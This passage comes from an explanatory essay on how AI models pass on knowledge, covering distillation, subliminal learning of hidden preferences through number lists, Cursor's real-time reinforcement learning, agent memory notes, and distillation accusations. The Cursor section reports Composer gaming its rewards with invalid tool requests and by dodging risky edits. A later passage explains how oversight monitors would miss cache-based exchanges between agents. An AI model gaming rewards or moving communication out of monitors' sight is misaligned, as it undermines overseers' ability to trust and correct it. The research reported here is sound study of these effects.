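These are average scores over the 17 benchmarks, and the receivers differ somewhat in ability, but the simple method loses about half its score between the first row and the last, while the trained translator loses about an eighth. Independently trained models are similar enough for a modest network to learn the conversion, but not for a weighted sum to do it well. The translator trained on 44 million distinct tokens, and Qwen3's training text was about 800,000 times as long. The commenters who doubted in 2023 that language models could exchange internal content with little compute were therefore too pessimistic about passing on what a model has just read.

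Similarity between models also limits how much they can gain from sharing caches. Fu and colleagues found that different models tend to answer different questions correctly, which is why combining them can help. They also found that larger receivers gained less from Cache-to-Cache, and attributed this partly to overlap between the receivers' knowledge and the senders'. If models become more alike as they become more capable, their caches should get easier to translate, but each cache will add less to what the receiver could work out by reading the same text.

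## Experiments on learning from another model's outputs

Distillation takes longer than sharing a cache, but it changes the student's weights, so the student retains what it learned. It also works between models from different companies, because the student's developer needs only the teacher's outputs.

Distillation avoids the step that Hanson thought was hard. Suppose the ticket office wants its own model to predict late departures as well as the port's model does. The port's model can predict the delay for a million past and invented sailings, and the ticket office can train its model on those predictions without knowing how the port's model makes them. A single prediction doesn't capture the skill, but enough of them show how the predicted delay changes with the weather, the day and the ship.

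### Words and probabilities

The simplest method is to train the student on the teacher's text as if it were any other text. Suppose the teacher is completing the sentence "Tonight's delay will be". It gives "short" a probability of 0.7, "moderate" 0.2 and "long" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The teacher picks one word at random according to its own probabilities, and the student receives only that word.

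A language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training on a token raises the student's score for that token and lowers its scores for the others. The table shows the size of each change before the developer multiplies it by the learning rate.

| What the student sees | "short" | "moderate" | "long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "short" (70% of the time) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
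| The word "moderate" (20%) | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| The word "long" (10%) | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| The teacher's probabilities | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The last row is the average of the other three, weighted by how often the teacher writes each word. In the long run, training on text therefore has the same effect as training on the probabilities, but any one word can be misleading. If the teacher happens to write "long", training pushes the student hard towards a word to which the teacher gave a low probability. The student would need about 900 completions of this sentence to estimate the probability of "long" with a typical error of one percentage point, whereas the teacher's probabilities give the exact figure at once.

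The probabilities also show the teacher's confidence in its prediction. A teacher that gave "short" a probability of 0.98 would usually produce the same word as this one, but the difference in confidence would matter to a passenger with a tight connection.

A developer can use the teacher's token probabilities only if the teacher's owner reveals them and the two models' vocabularies mostly overlap. A company that sells only its model's text output can withhold the probabilities.

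### Training on the student's own text

A student that trains only on its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an error in the third line of a calculation, it has to continue from a line the teacher would never have written. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write and the teacher mark:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
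2. At every position, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities, given what the student has written so far.
3. A program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

As *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, the student determines where the teacher gives guidance, and the teacher supplies the target probabilities there. The teacher therefore has to be reliable on text it wouldn't have written itself.

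The usual measure of the difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) sets it out for each position as a sum over the whole vocabulary:

D(student ‖ teacher) = Σ s × ln(s ÷ t)

Here s is the student's probability for a token and t is the teacher's. For the sentence about tonight's delay, the calculation is:

0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = −0.168 + 0.122 + 0.139 ≈ 0.092 nats

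A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

With a vocabulary as large as Qwen3's, computing the full sum at every position takes a lot of processing, so developers often keep only the tokens the student is most likely to write. The experiments in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) kept 16. A version that needs even less computation uses only the token the student wrote and treats ln(t ÷ s) as a reward. In the example, the student would receive +0.34 for writing "short", −0.41 for "moderate" and −0.69 for "long". *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that every token then gets its own reward. If a developer instead checked only whether the final answer was right, a student that wrote 1,000 tokens would get one piece of feedback for all of them.

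*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes how reverse KL penalises the student for writing things the teacher is unlikely to write, but largely ignores good answers that the student never produces. Suppose the teacher uses two methods equally often, and the student uses the first 99.9 per cent of the time. Reverse KL raises the student's score for the second method by only 0.007. Forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's, raises it by 0.499, about 70 times as much. But forward KL also pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might do, which may make a small student spread its probabilities too thinly. One solution is to train on the teacher's text first, so that the student starts using the second method, and then switch to on-policy distillation.

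### One student with several teachers

Distillation is also a possible way to do the difficult third step of the pooled-learning argument, combining what different copies have learned in one model. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* describes a multi-teacher method in which a program sends each question to the specialist teacher for that subject, and one student learns from all the teachers. The port's model could mark answers about sailings while the museum's model marked answers about the catalogue. Nobody would have to add the two teachers' weights together, so the method could be used even if the teachers had become very different. The student would still have to train on both subjects, and learning one could interfere with learning the other.

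*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) describes on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself that has extra information. For example, one copy might have the day's storm report in its context while the other answers without it. Training the second copy to match the first would move some of the report's content from a temporary cache into the model's weights, where it would last. If this worked reliably, a port could use it every night to preserve what its copies of the model had read that day.

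### What distillation costs

On-policy distillation takes more compute per token than training on existing text. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, generating a token with the student takes 16 billion operations, training the student on it takes 48 billion, and scoring it with the teacher takes 64 billion. That is 128 billion in total, compared with 48 billion for existing text, so on-policy distillation saves compute only if it needs far fewer tokens.

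Learning from another model's outputs can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. In 2025 the Qwen team tried both methods on a version of Qwen3-8B that had already trained on a larger model's text. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training rewards successful attempts, took 17,920 GPU-hours. It raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent. On-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to match a larger model's predictions for each word, raised the score to 74.4 per cent in about 1,800 GPU-hours, a tenth as many.

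Both methods started with a model that had already learned from 36 trillion tokens. Training on that much text takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 1.2 million GPU-hours if each GPU completes 400 trillion useful operations a second. The distillation run used less than 1/600 as much compute, partly because Qwen3-8B had already learned most of the mathematics it needed and only had to learn to use it better.

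Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared distillation with ordinary training from random weights. If a teacher already exists or will be used for many students, distillation is more efficient up to a certain amount of computing power, beyond which ordinary training catches up. That amount grows with the size of the student. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, it is generally better to train the student directly.

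Distillation that takes little compute could therefore speed up a takeoff mainly by letting a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, once one large model has learned to do the research.

### Where imitation falls short

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated these student models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests found little or no improvement on tasks that the training answers didn't cover well. The students had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. A student gets many more examples of its teacher's style than of any particular fact, because every answer shows the style and only a few mention the fact. If a student were trained on 100,000 replies from a port's AI model, the polite tone would appear in all of them, but the boarding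 place for a rarely used ferry might appear only once.

This 2023 result concerns fairly small sets of general conversation. Distillation aimed at a particular skill can do much better, as Qwen3-8B's mathematics scores show. Still, people who judge a student model by reading its answers may overestimate how much it has learned.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student's performance can decline once its teacher becomes too strong for it. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from the long chains of reasoning that larger models wrote, and learned more from shorter, simpler ones.

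One reason, according to *When to Follow the Teacher*, is that forward KL reinforces the teacher's choices without checking whether they help the student reach a correct answer. Suppose a strong teacher solves a timetable problem with a clever shortcut. A weak student succeeds only 20 per cent of the time with the shortcut but 60 per cent of the time with a slower method, so imitating the teacher would make it worse. The paper's method gives positive weight to teacher choices that improve the student's expected result and negative weight to those that reduce it. Measuring this directly would take a lot of computing power, because the student would have to finish the problem separately after each of the teacher's suggestions.

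A student model can sometimes surpass its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4's performance on language tasks was typically between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, far above its teacher's. The additional ability must have come from GPT-4's original training, and the teacher's answers mainly showed it which task to perform.

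A student with several specialist teachers might also surpass each of them overall by combining skills that no single teacher has. A student can also improve on a teacher whose errors are random. If the teacher has a 70 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, a student that has learned these probabilities can be right every time by choosing the most likely answer. But the teacher could have done the same, so this adds no knowledge. To go beyond what its teachers and its own earlier training contain, a student needs information from elsewhere, such as a program that checks proofs or a record of ferry departures.

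### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A student model can also learn traits nobody meant to teach it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could acquire a preference for an animal by training on lists of numbers written by another model with that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They discard any reply that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators, which leaves 10,000 examples. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instructions about cats, and trains on these lists. The researchers then ask it for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each. Qwen2.5-7B named cats 9.5 per cent of the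 time before training and, in one version of the experiment, 39.0 per cent afterwards.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in open models. They did not find it when the teacher and student started from different weights.

They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. A model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, illustrates the idea. Both weights start at 0. The model's score for "cat" is w₁, and its score for writing "378" is w₁ + w₂. A developer makes a cat-loving teacher by raising w₁ to 0.2, which also raises the score for "378" to 0.2. A student with the same starting weights then trains only on the teacher's score for "378". Both weights affect that score equally, so training raises each of them to 0.1. The student's score for "378" now matches the teacher's, and its score for "cat" has risen to 0.1.

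In an independently trained student, the score for "378" might depend on w₂ − w₁ instead. Training would then raise w₂ to 0.1 and lower w₁ to −0.1, which would reduce the student's preference for cats.

The general argument is similar. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be a table showing how each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by Jd. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is:

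d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

Because a square can't be negative, the student's first step can't move it away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about. According to the summary of the theorem in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), training under suitable conditions moves a student that shares the teacher's starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher.

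The theorem doesn't determine how much of a trait the student will acquire. It gives a condition under which transfer should occur but doesn't show that transfer requires it, so students with different starting weights might also acquire the trait. Much of the later dispute is about whether they can.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect on a small image classifier. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the network as having ten outputs for image classes and extra "ghost" outputs that had no role in the teacher's training. The ghost outputs changed anyway, because they used the same inner layers as the class outputs. The student trained only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on artificial inputs, yet it learned something about classifying real images. This shows the transfer of a skill and not just a preference, but the network was tiny and the student shared the teacher's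 starting weights.

### The claim that adapters cause the effect

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is an artifact of training LoRA adapters instead of all the model's weights. They varied the adapter's rank, which changes its size. The table gives the percentage of replies from Qwen2.5-7B that named the target animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
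|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 2.1 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 22.0 |

The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training could change all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The students had trained with a prompt that called the model Qwen. When the researchers tested the rank-8 cat student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the share of replies naming cats fell from 39.0 to 1.0 per cent. When they used the ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing, the share of replies naming the target animal was 97.9 per cent for wolves but only 0.6 per cent for cats.

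Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching the adapter on only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the prompt. They argue that the student can reproduce the teacher's numbers either by learning the pattern of digits directly or by acquiring the preference that produced it, and that a small adapter sometimes acquires the preference.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a compatible account. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, for example towards a preference. Students trained on text from a steered teacher learned the teacher's steering vector, even when the students' own writing didn't show the preference. A steering vector is a single direction in the model's activations, which is easy to fit into a small adapter.

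The evidence that full training removes the effect is weaker than the title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests. Nief and colleagues list one learning rate, but adapters of different ranks can need different rates, so some of the pattern in the table may come from using the wrong rate for some ranks. They also used only 10,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues cite another researcher's finding that full training does pass on the preference with far more data.

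### What the October experiments found

Tang and colleagues published their preprint in October 2026. They mostly used Pythia, a family of small open models built for studying how training works, and especially the version with 160 million weights. They made each teacher by training a model to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal. The teacher generated lists of numbers, the researchers filtered these, and a student trained on 10,000 of the filtered lists. The researchers then measured the probability that the student gave to the animal as the completion of 50 new sentences. Control students trained in the same way on numbers from a model without the preference.

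Results from training all the weights are mixed. Tang and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples with AdamW, the usual training method, which scales the change to each weight separately, and found no transfer of the preference at any of eight learning rates. The preference did transfer with plain gradient descent, which uses the gradient without this scaling, so the effect doesn't require an adapter.

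The successful students also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a company that wanted a useful model would have discarded them. Their loss rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats, which means the typical probability they gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of roughly 2.7 to 55.

Tang and colleagues tested these fully trained students only with teachers made from the same model. Their experiments with number lists across different starting weights used adapters instead of full training. The two results address separate objections, so they don't show that number lists can pass a preference to an independently trained student under full training.

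To find out which shared features matter, the researchers compared Pythia models that differed in starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. Some released models that supposedly had different starting weights had identical weights one step into training, so the researchers trained new ones. Transfer occurred in every condition. It also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo, a family with a different architecture. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argued in August that shared starting weights are required.

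### How large the effect was

Tang and colleagues tried many training settings for each pair of models, and many of the settings produced little or no effect. Averaging over all the runs could therefore hide a real effect that appears only with certain settings. The researchers instead counted the students whose probability for the animal was higher than that of every control student for the same pair of models and the same animal, whatever settings the control had used.

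The following table gives the share of students that qualified and their median rise in probability, in percentage points, over a control trained with the same settings.

| Teacher's and student's base models | Runs | Qualified, all animals | Median rise | Qualified, dog only | Median rise, dog only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 6,000 | 97% | 35.3 | 96% | 49.0 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 12,120 | 47% | 6.0 | 54% | 10.4 |
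| Different starting weights, same data order | 6,000 | 16% | 1.9 | 28% | 3.3 |
| Both different | 26,879 | 19% | 0.8 | 14% | 5.6 |

The medians include only students that exceeded every control. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 81 per cent of the students failed to do so, and half of the rest gained less than 0.8 points. Only about 9 in 100 of these runs exceeded every control and gained at least 0.8 points, whereas about 48 in 100 same-model runs exceeded every control and gained at least 35.3 points.

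The selection is a reasonable way to test whether transfer ever happens. When both features differed, 5,010 students qualified. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the labels marking which runs were controls, 586 or fewer qualified in 95 per cent of the shuffles. Chance therefore can't explain the result, but a developer can't infer from the medians what to expect from a typical run.

The comparison between 6.0 and 0.8 points also overstates the importance of shared starting weights, because the preference for dogs, which transferred unusually well, accounted for more than half the runs in one group and a quarter in the other. For dogs alone, the medians were 10.4 and 5.6, although far fewer students qualified when both features differed. In the OLMo models, shared starting weights made no detectable difference. Copies still had a large advantage in both families. The best-supported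 conclusion is that using exactly the same model helps a lot, while sharing only the random starting weights helps only in some families.

The signal in the numbers also seems to vary between models. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched how often the teacher used each number but had no other pattern. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger models trained to follow instructions, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. The small Pythia models may therefore pass on preferences in a cruder way than the models people use.

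### When the teacher's probabilities reveal the preference

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation. The teacher had learned from about 8,000 synthetic documents that people love bears. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, a filter removed any that named an animal, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for the rest.

This transferred the preference much more consistently. Every Pythia student of the same size as its teacher exceeded its control, and using the same model for both gave no clear advantage. The preference also transferred in 26 of 30 pairings between models of different sizes and families, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. All four failures paired the smallest Pythia student with a teacher of at least a billion weights, although a teacher made from that smallest model could pass the preference to much larger students. A few hundred distinct texts,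 used repeatedly, gave about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

Most of this can be explained by the teacher's probabilities, which contained information about bears even though the text never mentioned them. The teacher ranked bear-related tokens among its ten most likely far more often than the original model had. When the researchers kept only the teacher's top ten tokens and removed the names of ten animals, the effect dropped sharply. Almost none of it remained when the smallest Pythia model taught the next size up. Some remained in pairs made from the same model, though the tokens left in may have included other words related to bears.

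So the successful transfer between different models is mostly ordinary distillation, and it shows how much more a student can learn from probabilities than from the chosen words. A developer who checks only the text can therefore miss what the student is learning. If the port's model has an unwanted habit, the ticket office's model could acquire it along with the skill at predicting delays, much as Atkins's argument about entanglement would suggest.

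### From a favourite animal to a skill

These small changes in preference are weak evidence about whether models could pass on skills through unrelated data. Every student could already write the word "dog", and training only made that word more likely after certain sentences. Predicting late departures involves combining the weather, the tide, the ship and the day correctly for each sailing. A student that had never learned to do this would need to develop a new ability, and a shift in preference wouldn't be enough.

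The amount of information transferred is also tiny. Picking one animal from the 98 that Tang and colleagues considered takes fewer than 7 bits, while the 10,000 lists of up to ten numbers, each from 0 to 999, can hold about a million bits. Even if the student learned the animal perfectly, the lists would use more than 100,000 bits of capacity for each bit it learned, so this would be an impractical way to teach a complex skill.

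The weak results between independently trained models aren't evidence against ordinary distillation, though, because in ordinary distillation the training examples are about the skill itself. To test the hidden channel directly, researchers could train a teacher to predict ferry delays, have it write lists of numbers unrelated to ferries, have an independently trained student learn from those lists, and test the student on real sailings. Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, and Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands.

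## How AI systems in use pass on knowledge

A company with customers cares more about cost, reliability and secrecy than a laboratory running an experiment does, and these concerns affect how it moves knowledge between models. In publicly described products, developers copy whole models freely but otherwise pass on knowledge mostly through text and training.

### New models from old ones

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The Qwen team did the same with Qwen3.

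Weights also pass between companies. The software company Cursor sells a code editor with its own AI model, Composer. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for anyone to download. Copying the weights spared Cursor from repeating Kimi K2.5's training, which Epoch AI estimates took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or about 4 million GPU-hours at 400 trillion useful operations a second.

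It is harder to tell how much Composer 2.5 inherited from Composer 2. Cursor may have continued training from Composer 2's finished weights, or gone back to Kimi K2.5 and trained it again with better methods. In the second case, knowledge from Composer 2 could have reached Composer 2.5 only through training data and the engineers' experience. Version numbers don't show whether a model started from its predecessor's weights. From the name alone, GPT-5.5 could be GPT-5 with more training or a new model trained from random weights.

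A forum post, *Features that current AIs don’t have that future AIs will have*, describes the usual pattern as an occasional large update based on data that a team of people has curated.

### Learning from users every five hours

Cursor updates Composer much more often than that. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company applies reinforcement learning (RL) to its customers' reactions. Each cycle takes about five hours:

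1. Copies of the current model work for customers, and the editor records how the customers respond.
2. A program turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which are numbers that rate the model's behaviour.
3. Training adjusts all the weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor tests the new version to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything important.
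5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The copies supply records for one central training process instead of learning separately. This is pooled learning, in the slower form that requires no merging.

Cursor measured the gain for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edits remain in the customer's code | +2.28% |
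| The customer sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

An A/B test is better evidence than a comparison of one month with the next, because both versions face similar customers at the same time. But these are the seller's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles produced them. The improvements in quality are small. The largest change is in speed. Customers will like that, but it may only mean that the model learned to take fewer steps.

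The gains may be small partly because rewards convey little information. Suppose a cycle uses 2 billion tokens, in conversations of 10,000 tokens each, and each conversation produces one yes-or-no judgement. The text could hold up to 34 billion bits, but the 200,000 judgements hold at most 200,000 bits. A judgement can show that an edit was bad without showing what a good one would have looked like. If a programmer explains how her company's billing system works, training on rewards only makes the model more likely to behave in ways that customers tend to accept, and doesn't store the explanation.

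The rewards are also noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say training needs large batches to make progress. One of the main attractions of pooling is learning about rare events, and the noise makes this harder. If a particular kind of storm damage came up in ten conversations out of 200,000, its effect on the rewards would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Pooling can also spread bad habits. Composer uses tools to do things like read files and run commands, and at first Cursor discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool request. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples couldn't count against it. Later, it began asking customers clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. But because every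 copy uses the same weights, a bad habit can reach all customers within hours, just as an improvement can.

The five-hour cycle depends on quick feedback. Customers currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents (models that use tools to work through a task by themselves) to spend longer on each job before anyone looks at the result. Feedback will then be clearer, because customers will be judging finished work, but it will arrive less often, and faster pooling won't remove that delay.

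Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 as if nobody had yet discovered how to learn efficiently during deployment. Cursor's system hardly contradicts them, since it uses billions of tokens per cycle and Cursor reports quality gains of 2 or 3 per cent. It does show that learning during deployment is possible, at least for software, where a program can easily check whether an edit is still there an hour later. It doesn't show that such learning speeds up AI research. A better coding model should help AI researchers, who write a lot of code, but the share of edits that customers keep doesn't measure research ability.

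### Agents that leave notes for one another

Agents can also pass on what they learn by writing it down. A memory file holds facts about a project, and an agent reads it at the start of each session. A written skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent opens for a certain kind of task. Agents working at the same time can post findings on a message board.

At the ferry port, the memory file might record that the night ferry leaves from pier 7. A skill might contain instructions for rebooking passengers after a cancellation, and one agent might post a warning that the booking system has started rejecting children's tickets. Any model that can read these notes can use them. They last as long as somebody keeps them, but every agent must reread them each session.

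Rereading a memory file at the start of each session takes little compute. Processing a 2,000-token file with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 3.2 × 10¹³ operations. If a million sessions a day begin this way, the reading takes about 22 GPU-hours a day. Copies of the same model could avoid most of that by sharing a saved cache for the file.

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. That is 3 per cent of the million copies in Steinhardt's calculation. This figure doesn't measure how much the agents learn from one another, and they could be working on separate tasks without any contact. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000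 messages and files.

An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 gives some idea of what agents can achieve when they share notes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and posting their findings on a common forum. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing, they had recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week.

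The nine agents worked for about 89 hours each, or 800 hours in total. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in 80 hours between them, so part of the difference may come from the amount of work. The comparison also doesn't show how much the forum helped. If each agent has a 20 per cent chance of finding a good approach, at least one of nine agents that never communicate will find it about 87 per cent of the time, because the chance that all nine miss it is 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent.

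A controlled test would give nine agents the same 800 hours with the forum switched off, and one agent 800 hours by itself. The benefit of sharing would be the difference in results between the nine isolated agents and the nine connected ones. Researchers could test a written skill similarly by giving one agent the skill, another an unrelated document of the same length and a third nothing. Zhang and Emu's experiment shows why the unrelated document matters, since more than half of the improvement they measured remained after the messages were swapped. Until companies publish comparisons like these, the size of a group of agents is poor evidence that its members make one another more capable.

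### Why companies keep using text

Companies have reasons to prefer text that don't depend on how easily machines can share knowledge. This weakens the support Hanson might find in the popularity of written notes for his view that machines won't share knowledge much more easily than people do.

Text is convenient because a memory file still works after the developer replaces the model, whereas a saved cache or an adapter usually must be remade. Staff can also correct a wrong pier number in a few seconds, but would struggle to find and fix the same mistake in a model's weights.

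Keeping each customer's information in memory files instead of the weights also makes it easier to serve many customers at once, because they all use the same weights and a server can process their requests together. If an 8-billion-parameter model had separate weights for each of a million customers, the weights would fill 16 petabytes, and the server would have to load a different set for each customer. A million memory files of 2,000 tokens each would take up less than 10 gigabytes as compactly stored tokens. A million small adapters of the size that Doc-to-LoRA might produce would take up about 5 terabytes, but the server would still have to manage a separate adapter for each customer.

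People can also read text, which helps with oversight. Anthropic screens every action by its internal agents before they carry it out, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that another system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. If agents exchanged caches, these records would leave out part of what the agents told each other.

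Some people want AI systems to keep relying on text on principle. *Features that current AIs don't have that future AIs will have* predicted that AI systems would share internal states directly, perhaps so closely that all copies of Claude would in effect become one. A commenter objected that laboratories could reasonably agree to ban reasoning in internal states rather than treat it as inevitable. Another doubted that companies would hold back if the method made their models more capable. If the second commenter is right, the reliance on text may last only until an alternative works well enough to be worth the trouble.

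### Accusations of distillation

Some transfer between companies is informal. United Nations University's *The Hidden Technology Transfer in the Age of AI Conversations* describes people copying prompts and answers from one company's model into another's, but doesn't estimate how much knowledge moves this way. The knowledge doesn't last in the second model unless its developer later trains on the conversations.

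Developers worry more about rivals that collect answers in bulk. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI took the matter to the House Select Committee on China in February 2026. According to Just Security, a law and policy publication, OpenAI said that DeepSeek's employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs.

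Anthropic published more detailed accusations the same month. It said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company accused | Exchanges | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
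| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, use and coordination of tools |

Some of the requests closely match known distillation methods. In one, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which turns a short answer into a long worked example. In another, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria, which would let a developer use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student then gets feedback on its own attempts, even if its developer can't see the teacher's probabilities.

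A rival can apparently start collecting a new model's outputs almost as soon as customers can use it, although training on them takes longer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's collection campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The exchanges contained too little text to account for most of the knowledge in these companies' models. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text Qwen3 trained on. That text could still matter a lot for particular skills, as suggested by Qwen3-8B's gains in mathematics, which took little compute.

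Published Chinese research suggests how few examples developers may use to train one model on another's output. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company filings and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it.

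These papers are stronger evidence than the accusations in one respect, because the people who did the training describe it themselves. But they cover research projects, and don't show that any company's best commercial model depends on another company's model. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for more advanced companies to make breakthroughs.

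More accusations followed later in 2026. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack on the company. On 8 September, US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

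IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports OpenAI's claim that it had identified related activity among more than 15,000 users since July and linked a core group to people connected with Moonshot. OpenAI thought they were trying to extract the models' normally hidden reasoning. The article also covers a later report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their newest models. None of the three companies had publicly confirmed this.

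### Replies and missing evidence

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, includes a reply to the accusation against Alibaba from Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common way to compress models and said that Anthropic was trying to hold back Chinese competitors. According to the Reuters investigation, Chinese officials made a similar defence to the US Commerce Department in July but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

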